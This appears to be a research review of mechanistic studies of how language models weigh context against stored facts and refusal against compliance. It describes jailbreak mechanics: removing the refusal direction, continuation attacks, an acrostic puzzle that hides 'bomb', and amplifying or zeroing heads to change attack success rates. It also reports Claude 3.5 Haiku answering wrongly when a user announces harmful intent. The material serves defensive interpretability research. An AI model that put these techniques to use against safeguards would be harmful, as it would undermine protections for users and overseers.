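A prompt can displace a stored answer without contradicting it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a "suppression baseline", citing a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues. In that study, six language models did not give their stored answers in over 60% of cases when the prompt included additional text, whether or not the text was relevant. "Suppression" here describes only the models' answers, not inhibition inside the models.

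In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tracked the logits of the correct answer and of a competing word from the context. They asked models to complete sentences such as "Greece is located on the continent of" after an unrelated or loosely related context, such as "Japan is in Asia". In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, the logit of "Asia" rose. Placing a single random word, such as "Promotion", before the question also raised that word's logit. These words usually start with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, which can increase 10- to 100-fold when the words appear in the prompt.

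The researchers call this effect contextual entrainment. Unlike copying by induction heads, it needs no repeated sequence, but it does depend on content. A false statement such as "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" more than the true statement "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia", even though the question was about Greece.

Irrelevant or random words also lowered the correct answer's logit slightly in every model except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so softmax competition isn't the whole explanation. The drop was small compared with the gain in the other word's logit. Relevant context could help. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama 3.1 8B predicted "love" and "football", but when a sentence about Russian in Russia came first, its top predictions included "Spanish".

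To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues trained a mask that switches heads on or off, rewarding it for widening the gap between the correct word and the distracting one while removing few heads. For questions about capitals, the mask removed 36 of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads. On prompts that played no part in the training, the logits were:

| Heads | Word | Without context | With context |
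|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on | Correct | 19.51 | 20.68 |
| All heads on | Distracting | 8.75 | 12.99 |
| 36 heads off | Correct | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| 36 heads off | Distracting | 7.87 | 8.01 |

The context raised the distracting word's logit by 4.24 with all heads on, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads off. The correct word's logit hardly depended on these heads, so they mainly promote words from the context, and there is little sign that they inhibit retrieval of the fact. Switching them off lowered performance on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by at most about 3 percentage points.

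The mask selected different heads for different relations, from 30 heads for a country's language to 110 for products and their companies. Niu and colleagues argue that this contradicts Jin and colleagues' finding of universal context heads. But the sets overlap somewhat, and the heads that the earlier study identified using capitals also influenced other relations. The two results suggest that some heads copy many kinds of words while others specialise.

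Entrainment may also explain why single heads had so little effect on factual answers in Llama 3.1 8B. If dozens of heads promote a word just because it appears in the prompt, switching off L27H20 leaves most of them active. The tasks differ, though, because the entrainment prompts never make false claims about the subject of the question. Testing this explanation would require switching off the entrainment heads on prompts that make such claims.

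### An instruction that forbids the correct answer

A stored fact can also conflict with an instruction. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang and colleagues told Llama-2-7b-chat to complete statements such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" truthfully but without using a particular word. The model can meet both requirements when the forbidden word is "Florida", but not when it is "California".

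Forbidding the correct answer lowered its odds more than 1,000-fold on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 1,000-fold drop would take an answer from a probability of 96% to about 2%. The average probably overstates the effect for facts in general, because the researchers kept only prompts on which the odds fell at least 100-fold.

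"Forbidden Facts: An Investigation of Competing Objectives in Llama-2" splits the model's output at the last position into 1,057 components: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. It takes each component's output from the run that forbids "California" and inserts it into the run that forbids "Florida", leaving the other components' outputs unchanged. Replacing the 35 most important components, 28 heads and 7 MLPs, suppressed "California" as strongly as replacing all 1,057. The number was almost the same in larger models, at 36 in the 13B version and 34 in the 70B version, where the odds of the correct answer fell about 18,000-fold and 6,000-fold. Because the other components could not react to the replacement, the method measures only direct effects on the output and can't show whether these components inhibit those that retrieve the fact.

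The model's replacement answers suggest that forbidding an answer lowers its score rather than promoting an alternative. When "Football" is forbidden, the model usually gives the answer that would have ranked next without the prohibition, such as "Tennis", skipping close variants like "Futbol".

The 35 components vary widely. On average, the ten most important heads give the forbidden word 19.64% of their attention, compared with 0.86% for the rest, and their OV circuits tend to suppress whatever word they attend to. The top head, L18H9, fits this pattern well, with 57.1% of its attention on the forbidden word. But L31H27, which ranks twelfth, gives it only 0.04% and has a much less suppressive OV circuit. Another head, L19H13, attends more to the forbidden word than L31H27 does and has a more suppressive OV circuit, yet it is not among the 35. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain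 what determines where even one of the suppressing heads attends.

The heads that help suppress the forbidden word attend more to it when it is also the correct answer, which resembles copy suppression. Their behavior therefore depends on both the instruction and the stored fact they help to suppress.

One head, L27H29, tends to attend to "California" even when that word is not forbidden. The researchers exploited this with a small change to the prompt. When they forbade the irrelevant word "floor", the model completed the Golden Gate Bridge sentence with "California" 96.3% of the time. When they also changed "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California", the probability of "California" fell to 17.7%, and the top answer became "San Francisco". Replacing the outputs of the top three suppressing heads with their outputs from the run without "from California"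 raised the probability to 59.9%, and doing the same for four MLPs as well raised it to 94.3%.

The suppressing components therefore do not reliably track whether the user has forbidden a word. Saying "California" here breaks no rule, so a value of obedience would not suppress it. The prompt seems more likely to have triggered a collection of rough heuristics that usually produce obedience. A similar change also worked on the 13B model. Wang and colleagues found no such attack on the 70B model, but they had examined its heads much less closely.

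## Interventions on heads and directions that control refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, which can conflict with their training to follow instructions. Researchers study this conflict by changing a model's activations and measuring how often it still refuses. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. The attacks are jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past a model's refusals.

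### The refusal direction

Much of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues. They recorded the residual stream near the end of each prompt, averaged it over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and took the difference:

r = (average of h over harmful prompts) − (average of h over harmless prompts).

Here h is the stream at one layer. To remove this refusal direction, one subtracts the part of the stream that lies along it:

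h ← h − (h · r̂) · r̂,

where r̂ is r rescaled to length 1. Without this part of the stream, models comply with many requests they would otherwise refuse. Adding a multiple of r makes them refuse harmless requests.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used the same method on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, computing r from 128 prompts of each kind. When they subtracted r, the models complied with 80 to 85% of harmful requests, and when they added it, with at most 3% of harmless ones.

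These experiments show that researchers can shift the balance between refusing and complying, but not that two mechanisms compete. A shift along a single direction could mean that something favouring refusal has weakened, something favouring compliance has strengthened, or both. The subtraction also captures every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including any signal that the request is harmful.

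The refusal direction isn't unique either. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) described a cone of refusal directions, which is the set formed by adding several basic directions in different positive amounts. Cheng and colleagues compared r with two directions learned by training. The three had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, yet in Gemma and Llama they acted through largely the same connections. Their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one direction reproduced most of another's effect. Random circuits twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect. So finding several refusal directions doesn't show that a model has several refusal mechanisms.

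### How steering changes what heads write

Cheng and colleagues also tested which parts of the model carry the effect of steering. They steered the models while holding one part at its unsteered values, or while removing the steering vector from that part's input. The table shows how much of the effect was lost on average across the three models, with harmful and harmless prompts combined.

| Part held fixed or shielded from the vector | Loss of steering effect (percentage points) |
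|---|---|
| Attention shares (QK circuits) | 8.8 |
| Values that heads pass on (OV circuits) | 64.0 |
| Vector's direct effect on those values | 47.0 |
| Vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.2 |

Steering therefore works mainly by changing what heads write, and hardly at all by changing where they attend. In the name task, the S-inhibition heads instead worked mostly by redirecting attention.

But this result partly follows from the setup. Cheng and colleagues added the steering vector s at every token position, so a head picks it up wherever it attends. If one ignores the rescaling of the stream, the vector's direct contribution to a head's output is

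Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · s · W_OV = s · W_OV,

because the attention shares aᵢⱼ add up to one. Freezing the shares can't change this contribution. When a model refuses without steering, the evidence of harm sits at particular words, and where heads attend may matter much more.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, studied Qwen3-4B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. With reasoning switched off, some heads attended to the empty space where the reasoning would have gone. Removing these heads lowered a measure of refusal more than removing random heads did.

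When a vector steers a model toward refusal, some attention heads can still work against it. Cheng and colleagues mapped each head's response to such a vector in Gemma onto vocabulary words. Head L16H1 promoted words such as "forbidding", while L17H6 opposed the steering and suppressed words related to harm. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so that strengthening a concept in some heads produces its opposite in others. If so, this opposition could arise without any component that favours compliance.

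### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. If so, the refusal direction may at least partly capture an earlier judgement that the request is harmful.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how harm and refusal are connected in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they took the ten features in each layer closest to the refusal direction, then kept those with the most influence on the first word of the reply. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. The researchers called these refusal features and the rest harm features.

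To see whether harm features drive refusal features, they multiplied the harm features' activations by −3 and measured

suppression = (refusal activity before − refusal activity after) / (refusal activity before).

Suppression was 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for a random set of features 100 times larger. The probability that the reply would open with "I", as refusals often do, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama.

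Unlike most studies of refusal, this one changed one group of components and measured the other. It found that the harm features excite the refusal features, which weakened when the harm features did. But the factor of −3 exaggerates the strength of this effect. Part of the drop also has a simpler explanation. Yeo and colleagues chose all the features for their similarity to the refusal direction, so reversing the harm features removes some of that direction from the residual stream, where the refusal features probably read it. Random features don't have this overlap, so a better control would use other features that are equally close to the refusal direction.

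The chain from harm to refusal may be more complicated in models that reason before answering. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) found three separable directions in GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. One represents an early impression of harm, another represents refusal, and the third represents whether the model's written reasoning fits the prompt. Steering along the harm direction shifted behaviour smoothly, but steering along the refusal direction was brittle and made the model deliberate endlessly. The third direction affected whether the model relied on its own reasoning, and the study interprets it as a gate that determines whether reasoning overrides the first impression.

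A gate of this kind would not fit the formula that adds the shards' bids together, because one signal would control how much another counts. The smooth response to the harm direction is only weak evidence for the bidding picture.

### Safety heads and continuation heads

Studies of refusal have mostly looked for components that support it. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) also looked for components that oppose it, in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used an attack that exploits a model's tendency to continue text it seems to have started. The attack and the control prompt contain the same words, but the attack places some of them after the user's message instead of inside it.

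Deng and colleagues began by ranking heads with path patching. They compared the model's next-token probabilities on the control prompt (P_control), on the attack prompt (P_attack) and after patching one head (P_patched):

score = D(P_control ‖ P_attack) − D(P_control ‖ P_patched).

D is the KL divergence, and a high score is meant to show that the patch moves the model back toward refusal.

The formula doesn't fit the procedure they describe, which inserts a head's output from the attack run into the control run. Suppose the first term is 2. Patching an irrelevant head would leave the control run unchanged, so the second term would be 0 and the head would score 2, the highest possible score. A head that carried the attack's effect would score lower.

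The formula makes sense for patching in the reverse direction, from the control run into the attack run. An irrelevant head then scores 0, and a head that fully restores the control behaviour scores 2. Deng and colleagues report small values for most heads and large ones for a few, mainly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27 of LLaMA-2. That pattern fits the reverse direction, so the mistake is probably in the description, not the experiment. The mistake also matters less because they used the ranking only to select heads for a separate test.

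In that test, they set the output of each of the ten top-ranked heads to zero during the attack. They called a head a safety head if zeroing it raised the attack success rate, and a continuation head if zeroing it lowered the rate. In LLaMA-2, L27H7 is a safety head and L13H17 is a continuation head.

They then zeroed three heads of each type together, or multiplied their outputs by five. The table shows attack success rates in LLaMA-2 on three sets of harmful requests.

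| Intervention on three heads | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads × 5 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Continuation heads × 5 | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Safety heads × 0 | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Continuation heads × 0 | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Random heads × 0 | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |

Zeroing the random heads had almost no effect, averaged over three groups, so the other changes probably did not come from general damage to the model. But Deng and colleagues report no random control for the fivefold amplification, which takes the heads far outside their normal range. On AdvBench, amplifying the continuation heads raised attack success by 48 percentage points, while removing them lowered it by only 5. The smaller figure is a better guide to how much these heads contribute in an ordinary run.

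Deng and colleagues attribute the attack's success to competition between a tendency to continue text, learned in pretraining, and safety behaviour, learned in later training. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. They defined safety heads as heads whose removal raises attack success, so it's not surprising that amplifying those heads lowers it. This result mostly confirms the definition, though it wasn't guaranteed, because a head's effect could change sign at five times its normal strength. They also didn't examine either model before its safety training, so the experiments can't show which stage of training produced which heads.

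They also did not measure the activity of one group while changing the other, so the results show that the groups have opposite effects on behaviour, but not that one inhibits the other. Of the two heads named above, only L13H17 could inhibit the other within a forward pass, because it is in an earlier layer. One could test whether it does by removing L13H17 and measuring whether L27H7 writes more to the residual stream.

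Deng and colleagues also built a defence from the two groups. At each token, they run the model normally, once with the safety heads amplified threefold and once with the continuation heads amplified threefold, then combine the logits:

logits = normal + α · (safety-amplified − continuation-amplified).

In LLaMA-2, attack success fell from 26% to 11% on JailbreakBench and from 58% to 10% on MaliciousInstruct. With random heads, it fell only to 24% and 53%. Qwen showed a similar contrast, although its score on an instruction-following test dropped from 72.5% to 61.6%. A second model trained to imitate the defended one kept the safety gains and lost almost none of its ability to follow instructions.

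The random control shows that the choice of heads matters when one amplifies them. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because Deng and colleagues compared values of α on the same two test sets. The method amplifies the groups in separate runs and combines only the final logits, so it can work if the groups have opposed effects, even if they don't interact.

### What the safety heads respond to

Deng and colleagues then tested whether the safety heads recognise harm or produce refusals. They asked the models whether a request was harmful, so that "Yes" meant harmful and "No" meant acceptable, which reverses the usual link between harm and a negative reply. The table shows how often the models identified AdvBench requests as harmful when they multiplied the safety heads' output by different factors.

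| Model | × 0 | × 1 | × 3 | × 4 | × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 51.5% | 89.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 97.1% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 57.1% | 44.6% |

In LLaMA-2, the heads seem to help recognise harm. Amplifying them fivefold raised the share of harmless requests the model called harmful only from 0.2% to 2.0%, so a general bias toward "Yes" can't explain the result.

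In Qwen, removing the heads changed nothing, so recognition didn't depend on them. Amplifying them strongly made the model miss harmful requests, which Deng and colleagues interpret as an excessive tendency to refuse. The amplification may also have disrupted the model more generally, since the large drop in recognition appears only at four times the normal strength.

This experiment resembles the test proposed earlier for whether a component tracks an outcome. A component that represents caution should push the model towards "Yes" here, the cautious answer. LLaMA-2's safety heads do this, at least for this one question. Amplifying Qwen's heads pushes the model away from the cautious answer, as expected if they promote the form of a refusal regardless of its meaning in context. The components called "safety heads" therefore do different things in the two models.

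The continuation heads have not had a comparable test. They might promote helping the user, but they might equally promote continuing any text that has already started, in which case they would be a product of next-word prediction rather than reflect a value. Testing whether they also increase compliance with ordinary harmless requests, when there is no text to continue, would help decide between the two.

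### What survives a successful attack

An attack that keeps the model from recognizing harm should weaken the model's harm features, while one that blocks the path from harm to refusal should leave those features active and weaken the refusal features. Results differ across studies on which happens.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, report that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's perception of harm. They also found that a vector derived from one type of jailbreak made other types less effective, which suggests that different attacks partly share a mechanism.

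Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, emphasise what remains under attack. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, using pairs in which the model refused a harmful request but complied with an attack version of it. Out of about 10,000 attack prompts, only 176 pairs qualified for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2. They projected the refusal direction back through the OV circuits and measured how much each head contributed to it. About 20 heads in each model, mostly in early layers, contributed less under attack, and a similar number, mostly in middle layers, contributed more.

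To imitate an attack, Yin and colleagues subtracted each early head's share of the refusal direction from its output on ordinary harmful requests. Changing eight heads raised attack success from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Changing about 20 random heads in the same way raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. Weakening a few heads is therefore enough to produce compliance, though Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may also work in other ways. The size of the subtraction also depends on how strongly a head can write to the refusal direction, so the chosen heads may have been changed more than the random ones.

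The middle-layer heads are weaker evidence that the model still recognises harm. Their extra activity came mainly from the text the attack had added, not from the harmful request itself, so they might respond to signs of an attack. Suppressing them lowered activity along the refusal direction in later heads by 14% in Llama-3 and 18% in Llama-2, but some of this drop would follow from the subtraction alone.

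This activity is also only relatively robust. In Yin and colleagues' averages, successful attacks lowered it by about 28% in Llama-3 and 44% in Llama-2, compared with plain harmful requests. Because they measured the refusal direction, they can't cleanly separate how much of the remaining activity reflects recognition of harm from how much reflects a tendency to refuse.

Yeo and colleagues did measure the two separately. They took disguised harmful requests, had another model rewrite them in plain terms, and compared the features' activity on the two versions:

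| Model | Features | Drop in successful attacks | Drop in failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Refusal | 73% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harm | 49% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, harm features mostly persisted while refusal features weakened considerably. In Gemma, both weakened a lot. The studies may therefore disagree because they used different models and attacks, as well as different ways of measuring harm. In both models, successful attacks weakened refusal features more than harm features, so the attacks probably did more than hide the harm.

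Other evidence also suggests that models can hold information about harm without acting on it. Yin and colleagues built a detector from internal activations that identified harmful prompts much better than the models' own refusals did. Yan and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests remained clearly distinguishable inside Qwen3-4B whether or not it reasoned first. But signals for refusal and compliance overlapped during its reasoning, and it complied with harmful requests more often than when reasoning was switched off. A detector shows only that the information is present, though, and the model may not use it to decide whether to refuse.

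None of these studies shows that a component favouring compliance inhibits the refusal features. An attack changes the input, so refusal features may instead weaken because they receive less excitation. Yin and colleagues leave the connections between their two groups of heads to future work.

### Refusal can weaken without an attack

*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (2026) found that adding neutral instructions to a harmful request makes models of several types and sizes refuse less often. "Inhibit" in the title refers to this change in behaviour. The study analysed the internals of one model, Qwen3-1.7B, and found that its directions for harm, refusal and instructions partly overlap.

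The neutral instructions seemed to change which directions control refusal. When they were present, a steering vector computed without them couldn't restore refusal, but some vectors related to instructions and unrelated to refusal could. If the instructions had only added a push toward compliance, a strong enough push along the original refusal direction should have overcome it. A value that needs a different direction whenever the prompt contains an extra instruction would be hard to identify across situations. This evidence comes from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

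### Dormant refusal features

Models also have backup mechanisms for refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B for features whose removal makes the models comply with harmful requests. They started with features close to the refusal direction and discarded those that had little effect on the probability of "I" as the first word. This left 2,538 features in Gemma and 110 in LLaMA. Removing the features selected for each prompt made Gemma comply with 33% of 861 harmful prompts and LLaMA with 70%. Removing the same number of random active features made Gemma comply with five prompts and LLaMA with none.

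Many of the selected features, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in LLaMA, were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed necessary. When Prakash and colleagues left these inactive features out of the ablation, the number of prompts with which the models complied fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in LLaMA. They concluded that removing the active features lets the inactive ones become active and compensate, a form of self-repair. When they tested this by removing only the active features, 74% of the inactive features in LLaMA became active.

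About 97% of those features became active at the marker that opens the text. This is a strange place for a backup refusal, because the marker comes before the request and activity there can't depend on what the user asked. Yeo and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, excluded the marker from their own study because its unusually large activations seemed uninformative. The features might still matter for refusal, since attention can carry information from the marker to later positions, but some may be a side effect of disturbing the model.

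The evidence for a real backup is stronger in Gemma, where the silent features became active at a wider range of positions. When Prakash and colleagues forced such features on during harmless requests, Gemma described meditation as harmful and, at higher settings, refused to discuss it. LLaMA only produced garbled text containing the word "no".

Like the backup heads in the name task, the silent features seem to be inhibited by components that have the same effect on the output, so this isn't competition. The result is still the closest any of these refusal studies comes to measuring inhibition. It also complicates tests of whether refusal and compliance inhibit each other, because removing some refusal features may activate others that do the same job, leaving behaviour almost unchanged.

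## Tracing refusal against answering in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Deng and colleagues changed a few safety and continuation heads and counted how often models refused, but they left the steps between request and reply largely unexamined. Two Anthropic studies from 2025 traced those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in October 2024. One followed a jailbreak word by word, and the other examined why the model gives wrong answers to users who say they intend harm.

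### How the model refuses a plain request

Lindsey and colleagues began with an attribution graph for a direct request for bomb-making instructions. They traced back from "I", the word that usually opens the model's refusals. In the graph, "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons, which combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These, together with features for a conversation between a human and an assistant, activate "harmful request" and refusal features, which raise the logit of "I".

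The general "harmful request" features seem to come from fine-tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These features receive input from features for particular harms, such as blackmail, which are also active in ordinary text. When the researchers trained transcoders only on pretraining text, they found very few refusal features. They suspect that the model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and fine-tuning then connects them to a common refusal. This agrees with Yeo and colleagues' finding that harm features excite refusal features in two smaller models.

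Refusal features can also inhibit other cautious replies. When a user asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, the model refuses with an apology. In the graph, the features for refusal and for the assistant's role have negative edges to features for warning the user. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for human-assistant conversation, the standard refusal disappeared and the model opened with a warning about the gas. They think fine-tuning favoured the apology so strongly that it now displaces an equally appropriate warning. Because both replies are cautious, this example provides little evidence about conflict between caution and helpfulness.

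### A request hidden in a puzzle

The jailbreak prompt contained a phrase of four unrelated words beginning with B, O, M and B, with instructions to put the first letters together, explain how to make what they spelled, and answer immediately. The model wrote "BOMB" and a sentence of partial instructions. It began the next sentence with "However" and said it could not provide details.

The graph suggests that there was no refusal at the start for the puzzle to suppress. Each word of the puzzle separately raised the logits of outputs with its own letter in the right place, and these contributions combined only in the output. No feature represented the finished word before the model wrote it. The model almost always got the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it then made an error, such as "BOMBO". This would be consistent with the model assembling letters before it had identified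 the word.

Once "BOMB" was part of the text, the model could process it like any other word, but it didn't refuse. Lindsey and colleagues found two plausible refusal-related features at that position, active at only about 30% and 10% of their maximum on the direct request. The next few words, "To make a bomb", came mostly from copying and simple grammar. The researchers think the model didn't refuse because its attention heads had not combined the active features for bombs and for a how-to request into a request to *make* a bomb.

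To test this, the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature on the word "BOMB" at ten times the level it reached later in the reply. The "harmful request" features became active, and the model could then refuse immediately. Ten times is far outside the normal range, but the feature's content mattered as well as the strength of its activation. When the researchers activated features that respond more generally to the word "bomb", at a range of strengths, refusal never became the most likely outcome. Its probability rose from almost nothing to 6% at most.

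The intervention produced a refusal only when the researchers let attention change in response. So at least part of the path from "make a bomb" to refusal depends on where attention heads attend, which the attribution graph treats as fixed.

Up to this point, the model had failed to refuse because its refusal circuit received too little excitation. A researcher who saw only that the model complied could easily have concluded instead that a compliance circuit was suppressing refusal.

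### Refusing in the middle of a sentence

After the model had written "To make a bomb,", both of the "making a bomb" features from the direct request were now active, at about 80% of their earlier level. The model was still most likely to finish the explanation, but it had a probability of about 5% of switching to a refusal that began with "I". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced one word of the puzzle with another that has the same first letter, the model was very likely to refuse at this point.

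One word later, the model avoided giving instructions in about 30% of completions by finishing the phrase vaguely and adding that it would not provide specifics, which kept the sentence grammatical. The researchers examined every plausible alternative at each position after the first ingredient and found that the model would almost certainly continue the list until the end of the clause or sentence.

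Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes this to a tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms, in which many features push the model to finish a sentence it has started even when it has detected that it should refuse. The probabilities fit this account, but they don't show that the grammar features inhibit the refusal features. The refusal features might be equally active throughout the sentence, with "I" being a bad continuation of an unfinished list. In that case the two groups would only be pushing the output in different directions. One could test this by weakening the grammar features mid-sentence and measuring whether the refusal features become more active.

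The model began to refuse at the start of the next sentence. In the graph, the "harmful request" features combined with "new sentence" features, which are active on full stops, to raise the logit of "However". Another group of refusal features opposed this by lowering the logit of "However" and raising that of "I", which would have started a more direct refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues then set the "new sentence" features to zero. The result depended on what they did with attention:

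| Attention | What the model did without the "new sentence" features |
|---|---|
| Frozen at its original values | Mostly refused directly, without "However" |
| Free to change | Continued to comply |

With attention frozen, the heads kept reading from the same positions, and the model still refused but with a different opening word. With attention free to change, the loss of the "new sentence" features presumably changed what the heads read, and the refusal disappeared. This suggests that the refusal itself depends on these features through a mechanism that the graph leaves out, whereas the frozen experiment alone would have suggested that they affect only its wording. The jailbreak also became somewhat more effective when the prompt included an instruction not to use punctuation, which fits this explanation.

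This detailed account covers one prompt, which Lindsey and colleagues chose to publish because the method worked on it. They report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A refusal that ignores the question

The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal research notes, describes an attack prompt that spelled "bomb" as four separate capital letters, without the puzzle, and again asked how to make one. The model refused. The researchers had expected this refusal to work like its refusal of the direct request, but the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb. Instead, features for "bomb" fed the "harmful request" features more or less directly.

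If so, the verb in the request should hardly matter, and the researchers found that it didn't. The model also refused when they asked how to *detect* a bomb, with "bomb" spelled out in the same way, and said that it doesn't provide advice about *creating* explosives. But it answered the detection question when "bomb" was spelled normally or concealed in the four-word puzzle.

The researchers could not find the cause of the refusal. One "bomb" feature seemed to promote it, but that feature was more active on the normally spelled question about detection, which the model answered. Tracing further back led mostly to error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The researchers speculate that the separated letters resemble attacks the model saw in training, but they have no direct evidence for this.

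Anthropic's researchers did explain the odd reference to creating explosives. After "I do not provide", the sentence needs something the model would refuse to do. In the graph for the word "creating", features for bombs combined with features for a refusing assistant. When the researchers set the refusing features to −10 times their normal activation, the features that promote "making" became inactive, and the sentence continued with "bomb detection", an accurate description of the request.

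So the pressure to finish a sentence consistently can prolong a refusal as well as compliance. Because this pressure favours whichever reply the model has already started, its opposition to refusal in the jailbreak does not look like a value of helpfulness. The refusal of the question about detection probably doesn't reflect a value of preventing harm either, because such a value should depend on what the user could do with the answer, and here the response changed with the spelling.

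### Wrong answers for users who announce bad intentions

The jailbreak account left out attention. The November issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses Kamath and colleagues' method, which splits attention scores by pairs of features, to study what the researchers call harm pressure. When a user asks a multiple-choice question after stating an intention to do harm with the answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku often picks a wrong option instead of refusing.

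The researchers wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement of harmful intent. The table shows the model's accuracy with and without the statement, and after three interventions described below.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No harmful intent | 100% |
| Harmful intent | 48.1% |
| Harmful intent, steering against "refuse and redirect" | 93% |
| The same steering, only in the queries of some middle-layer heads | 93% |
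| Harmful intent, strengthening "harm detection" on the wrong option | 81% |

The model answered 62 of 129 questions correctly (48.1%), about what guessing would produce. If it were deliberately choosing the wrong answer whenever it saw harmful intent, its accuracy should be close to zero. The result suggests instead that harmful intent disrupts how the model selects an answer. But this is an average, so the model might also reliably reverse its answer on about half the questions and ignore the statement on the rest.

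Kamath and colleagues had already found that when the model answers a multiple-choice question, a small set of heads attends from the end of the prompt to the correct option and carries its letter to the end. The attention score rises when two features are both active. One is on the key side (the position that a head might attend to) and marks an option as correct. The other is on the query side (the position from which the head attends) and marks that the model needs to give a multiple-choice answer. Steering the "correct answer" feature down on one option and up on another changed the model's choice.

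Anthropic's researchers considered three ways in which harmful intent could interfere with this:

- The model might come to represent the wrong option as correct. But although the "correct answer" feature was less active overall under harm pressure, it was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases.
- The heads might still select the right option, with a later component reversing the choice. In that case they would still attend more to the right option, but often they attended more to the wrong one.
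- Features related to refusal might keep the heads from attending to the right option. The evidence supports this explanation.

### How "refuse and redirect" changes attention

One refusal feature stood out for its strong negative interactions at these heads when the model gave a wrong answer. Across a broad collection of texts, this feature is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, so the researchers labelled it "refuse and redirect".

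The "refuse and redirect" feature interacted with "harm detection" features, which are active on harmful phrases. The attention score falls when "refuse and redirect" is active on the query side and "harm detection" on the key side. Compared with 1,000 random pairs of features at a typical answer-selecting head, this effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average. The interaction between "refuse and redirect" and the "correct answer" feature was negligible, though one might expect the first to work against the second.

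That makes the pair unusual, but the figure doesn't say how much it changes the attention on a given question, which also depends on how active the two features are. A simplified version of Kamath and colleagues' sum, with only the two relevant pairs, shows how the effect works:

score of an option = P · m · c − N · r · h.

Here m, c, r and h are the activities of four features: m for needing a multiple-choice answer, c for "correct answer" on that option, r for "refuse and redirect", and h for "harm detection" on that option. P and N are positive numbers set by the head's weights.

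Suppose the first term gives the right option a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 1. Without the second term, the right option gets 88% of the attention that the two share. If the second term subtracts 3 from the right option's score and 0.5 from the wrong one's, the scores become 0 and 0.5, and the right option's share drops to 38%. Subtracting 3 from both would leave the share at 88%, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. For the mechanism to work, "harm detection" must be more active on the right option than on the wrong one. This is plausible, since the right option is the one that would help the user do harm.

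In this account, the model can mark the right option as correct and still give the other letter, because the heads that carry the letter forward have read from the wrong place. The model does not need to reason that it should mislead the user.

### How strong the steering results are

Steering against "refuse and redirect" restored accuracy to 93%, and attention moved back to the right option. The researchers got the same result when they steered only the query inputs to certain middle-layer heads. This second result is more convincing because changing a refusal feature everywhere could improve the answers in many ways, such as by making the whole reply less cautious. The narrower intervention rules out most of these, since it can affect the answer only by changing where those heads attend.

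The recovery may still overstate the feature's effect in an ordinary run. If the steering pushed r below zero, the second term of the formula would change sign, and "harm detection" would increase attention to the right option instead of reducing it.

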